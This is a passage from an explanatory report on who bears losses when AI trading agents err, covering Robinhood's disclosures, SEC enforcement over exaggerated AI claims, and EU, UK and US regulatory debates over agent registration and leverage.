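Under Robinhood's disclosures for outside agents, customers "assume all risk" for orders their agent places, and Robinhood isn't responsible for losses from the agent's decisions. Robinhood says it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. It offers to compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and to help resolve disputes, but it doesn't promise refunds.

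Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes an AI trading bot that mistakenly sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip, and warns that users are responsible.

A company can't use its terms to cancel duties that securities law gives it. But if a broker made no recommendation and only carried out the order it received, it may have had few duties to breach. Who pays would therefore depend on what went wrong:

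| What goes wrong | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The user approves a sound trade and the market moves against it | The user |
| The company's agent recommends a clearly unsuitable trade and the user approves it | The user at first, with a possible claim against the company |
| The user approves four contracts and the company's software sends 20 | The company or the broker, because the user never authorized the rest |
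| An outside agent misreads a request at Robinhood | The customer, under Robinhood's terms |
| A securities broker fails and customers' assets are missing | An industry-funded scheme, up to $500,000 per customer |

The scheme in the last row, run by the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, doesn't cover trading losses or futures accounts.

Even a user with a good claim may find it hard to recover a loss. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that clients who sue under the federal law on investment advisers can cancel the contract and recover what they paid, but can't claim damages. Someone who paid $240 for an agent's careless advice and lost $20,000 on shares might get back only the $240 under that law. To recover the $20,000, they would need another claim, such as negligence under state law.

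Registration makes some claims easier to bring. Customers can take a FINRA member to arbitration, and the CFTC hears customers' complaints against firms registered with it. A user with a claim against an unregistered startup may have only the courts or whatever process the startup's terms provide, and the startup might not have the money to pay. The joint liability in the Phantom letter helps if the startup can't pay, but it covers only violations of the law, not ordinary trading losses.

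Robinhood published these disclosures four months before it announced its built-in agents, and it is unconfirmed whether customers bear the same risk with those agents. Robinhood would find it harder to deny responsibility for them, because it supplies them and chooses which models customers can use. The same reasoning applies to Catalyst.

### False claims about AI

Regulators can act against misleading marketing without new rules on agents. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first two cases over exaggerated claims about AI investing. Delphia, an investment adviser, paid $225,000 after saying it used AI to analyze its clients' data and predict which companies would succeed, a capability it had never built. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after falsely claiming, among other things, to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

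In a larger case, the hedge fund manager BlueCrest moved its best traders to a private fund and replaced them with an algorithm, without properly telling its clients. Debevoise notes that the algorithm did worse than the firm's human traders. In 2020 BlueCrest agreed to pay $170 million, including a penalty of about $37 million.

The case of Titan, an investment app, is even more relevant to Catalyst, although it wasn't about AI. Titan advertised annualized returns of up to 2,700 percent on a crypto strategy by assuming that returns from the first three weeks would continue for a year. With compounding, a gain of about 21 percent in three weeks is enough to produce that figure. In 2023 Titan agreed to an $850,000 penalty and repaid about $192,000 more. Catalyst's pilot also lasted about three weeks, so the company was wise not to advertise returns from it.

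The SEC has kept bringing AI cases under its current chairman, Paul Atkins. In the first, it accused Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app, of defrauding investors in his startup, according to PLANADVISER's *What Can the SEC Do With AI*.

### Rules in the EU and the UK

European regulators also apply their existing rules to AI, but those rules protect everyday investors more in several ways. In the EU, a firm that gives personal recommendations or makes investment decisions on a client's behalf must check that its proposals suit the client. Even when it gives no advice, it must usually check that a customer understands a complex product such as a derivative. The EU's markets regulator said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions made with AI.

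The EU and the UK both limit leverage on contracts for difference, which follow an asset's price much as perpetual futures do. The EU limit for crypto is two times, so a 10 percent fall in price would cost a trader at that limit a fifth of the money they put up. The UK bans the sale of crypto derivatives to most everyday investors. Both the EU and the UK ban payment for order flow, which removes one reason for brokers to encourage trading.

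UK firms must also try to avoid foreseeable harm to their customers, and an ombudsman can order them to pay compensation without a court case. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) reports that the UK's competition authority issued guidance on AI agents in March 2026 that stresses transparency and human oversight. An agent that Catalyst could offer in the United States might therefore need a different product range and business model in London or Paris.

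### Lighter or stricter rules

The best argument for lighter rules is that they could give people like the farmer access to tools that only professionals have now. *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* compares AI to the electronic trading systems of the 1990s. The SEC first let those systems develop under no-action letters, then wrote rules that treated them as brokers instead of full exchanges. Atkins argues that rigid rules could push new products overseas, but that firms should stay responsible for the tools they use. The comparison is limited because those systems matched people's orders and didn't suggest what to buy.

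Another argument is that registration costs make it harder for small firms to compete. Robinhood is already registered and can spread its legal costs over 29 million customers. A startup with $30 million can probably afford to register too, but a small software project might not. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFTC Issues RFI on Identifying Regulations to Facilitate Innovation and Competition* (2026) reports that in June 2026, following an executive order, the CFTC asked which of its rules might be holding back financial technology firms. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce has also warned against "an overly broad reading" of the word "broker", in a statement carried by Mondo Visione.

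The case for stricter rules begins with unclear liability. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about agents on brokers' platforms. They asked when an agent's developer must register, whether a broker's duties change when a customer brings an outside agent, and whether the SEC had required limits on funding or order size. They requested answers by 31 July, but no reply had become public by early December.

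The letter also urges the SEC to revisit the issues behind a 2023 proposal that would have required firms to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in software that steers investors. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025. The current guidance relies heavily on disclosure. But in the savings-plan experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a general warning about the bank's bonus made no measurable difference, which gives some support for limiting fees and leverage rather than adding similar warnings.

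Both sides should worry that the current guidance rewards software for being less helpful. An app that forwards a foolish order without comment has a better chance of avoiding registration than one that warns against it. A lighter form of registration could fix this by letting agents give personal advice, subject to a duty of care, strict limits on losses and a ban on pay based on trading volume. That would suit the farmer, but not a company that makes most of its money from power traders.

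The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, is working on both problems. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Chair Michael Selig Signals Push for Formal Regulations* (2026) reports that the agency is preparing formal rules on when developers of trading software must register. Selig has also said AI used for trading or financial advice will need guardrails, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. The Phantom letter will expire once the CFTC issues its rules for software providers, so Liquid may soon lose one of the documents it relies on.
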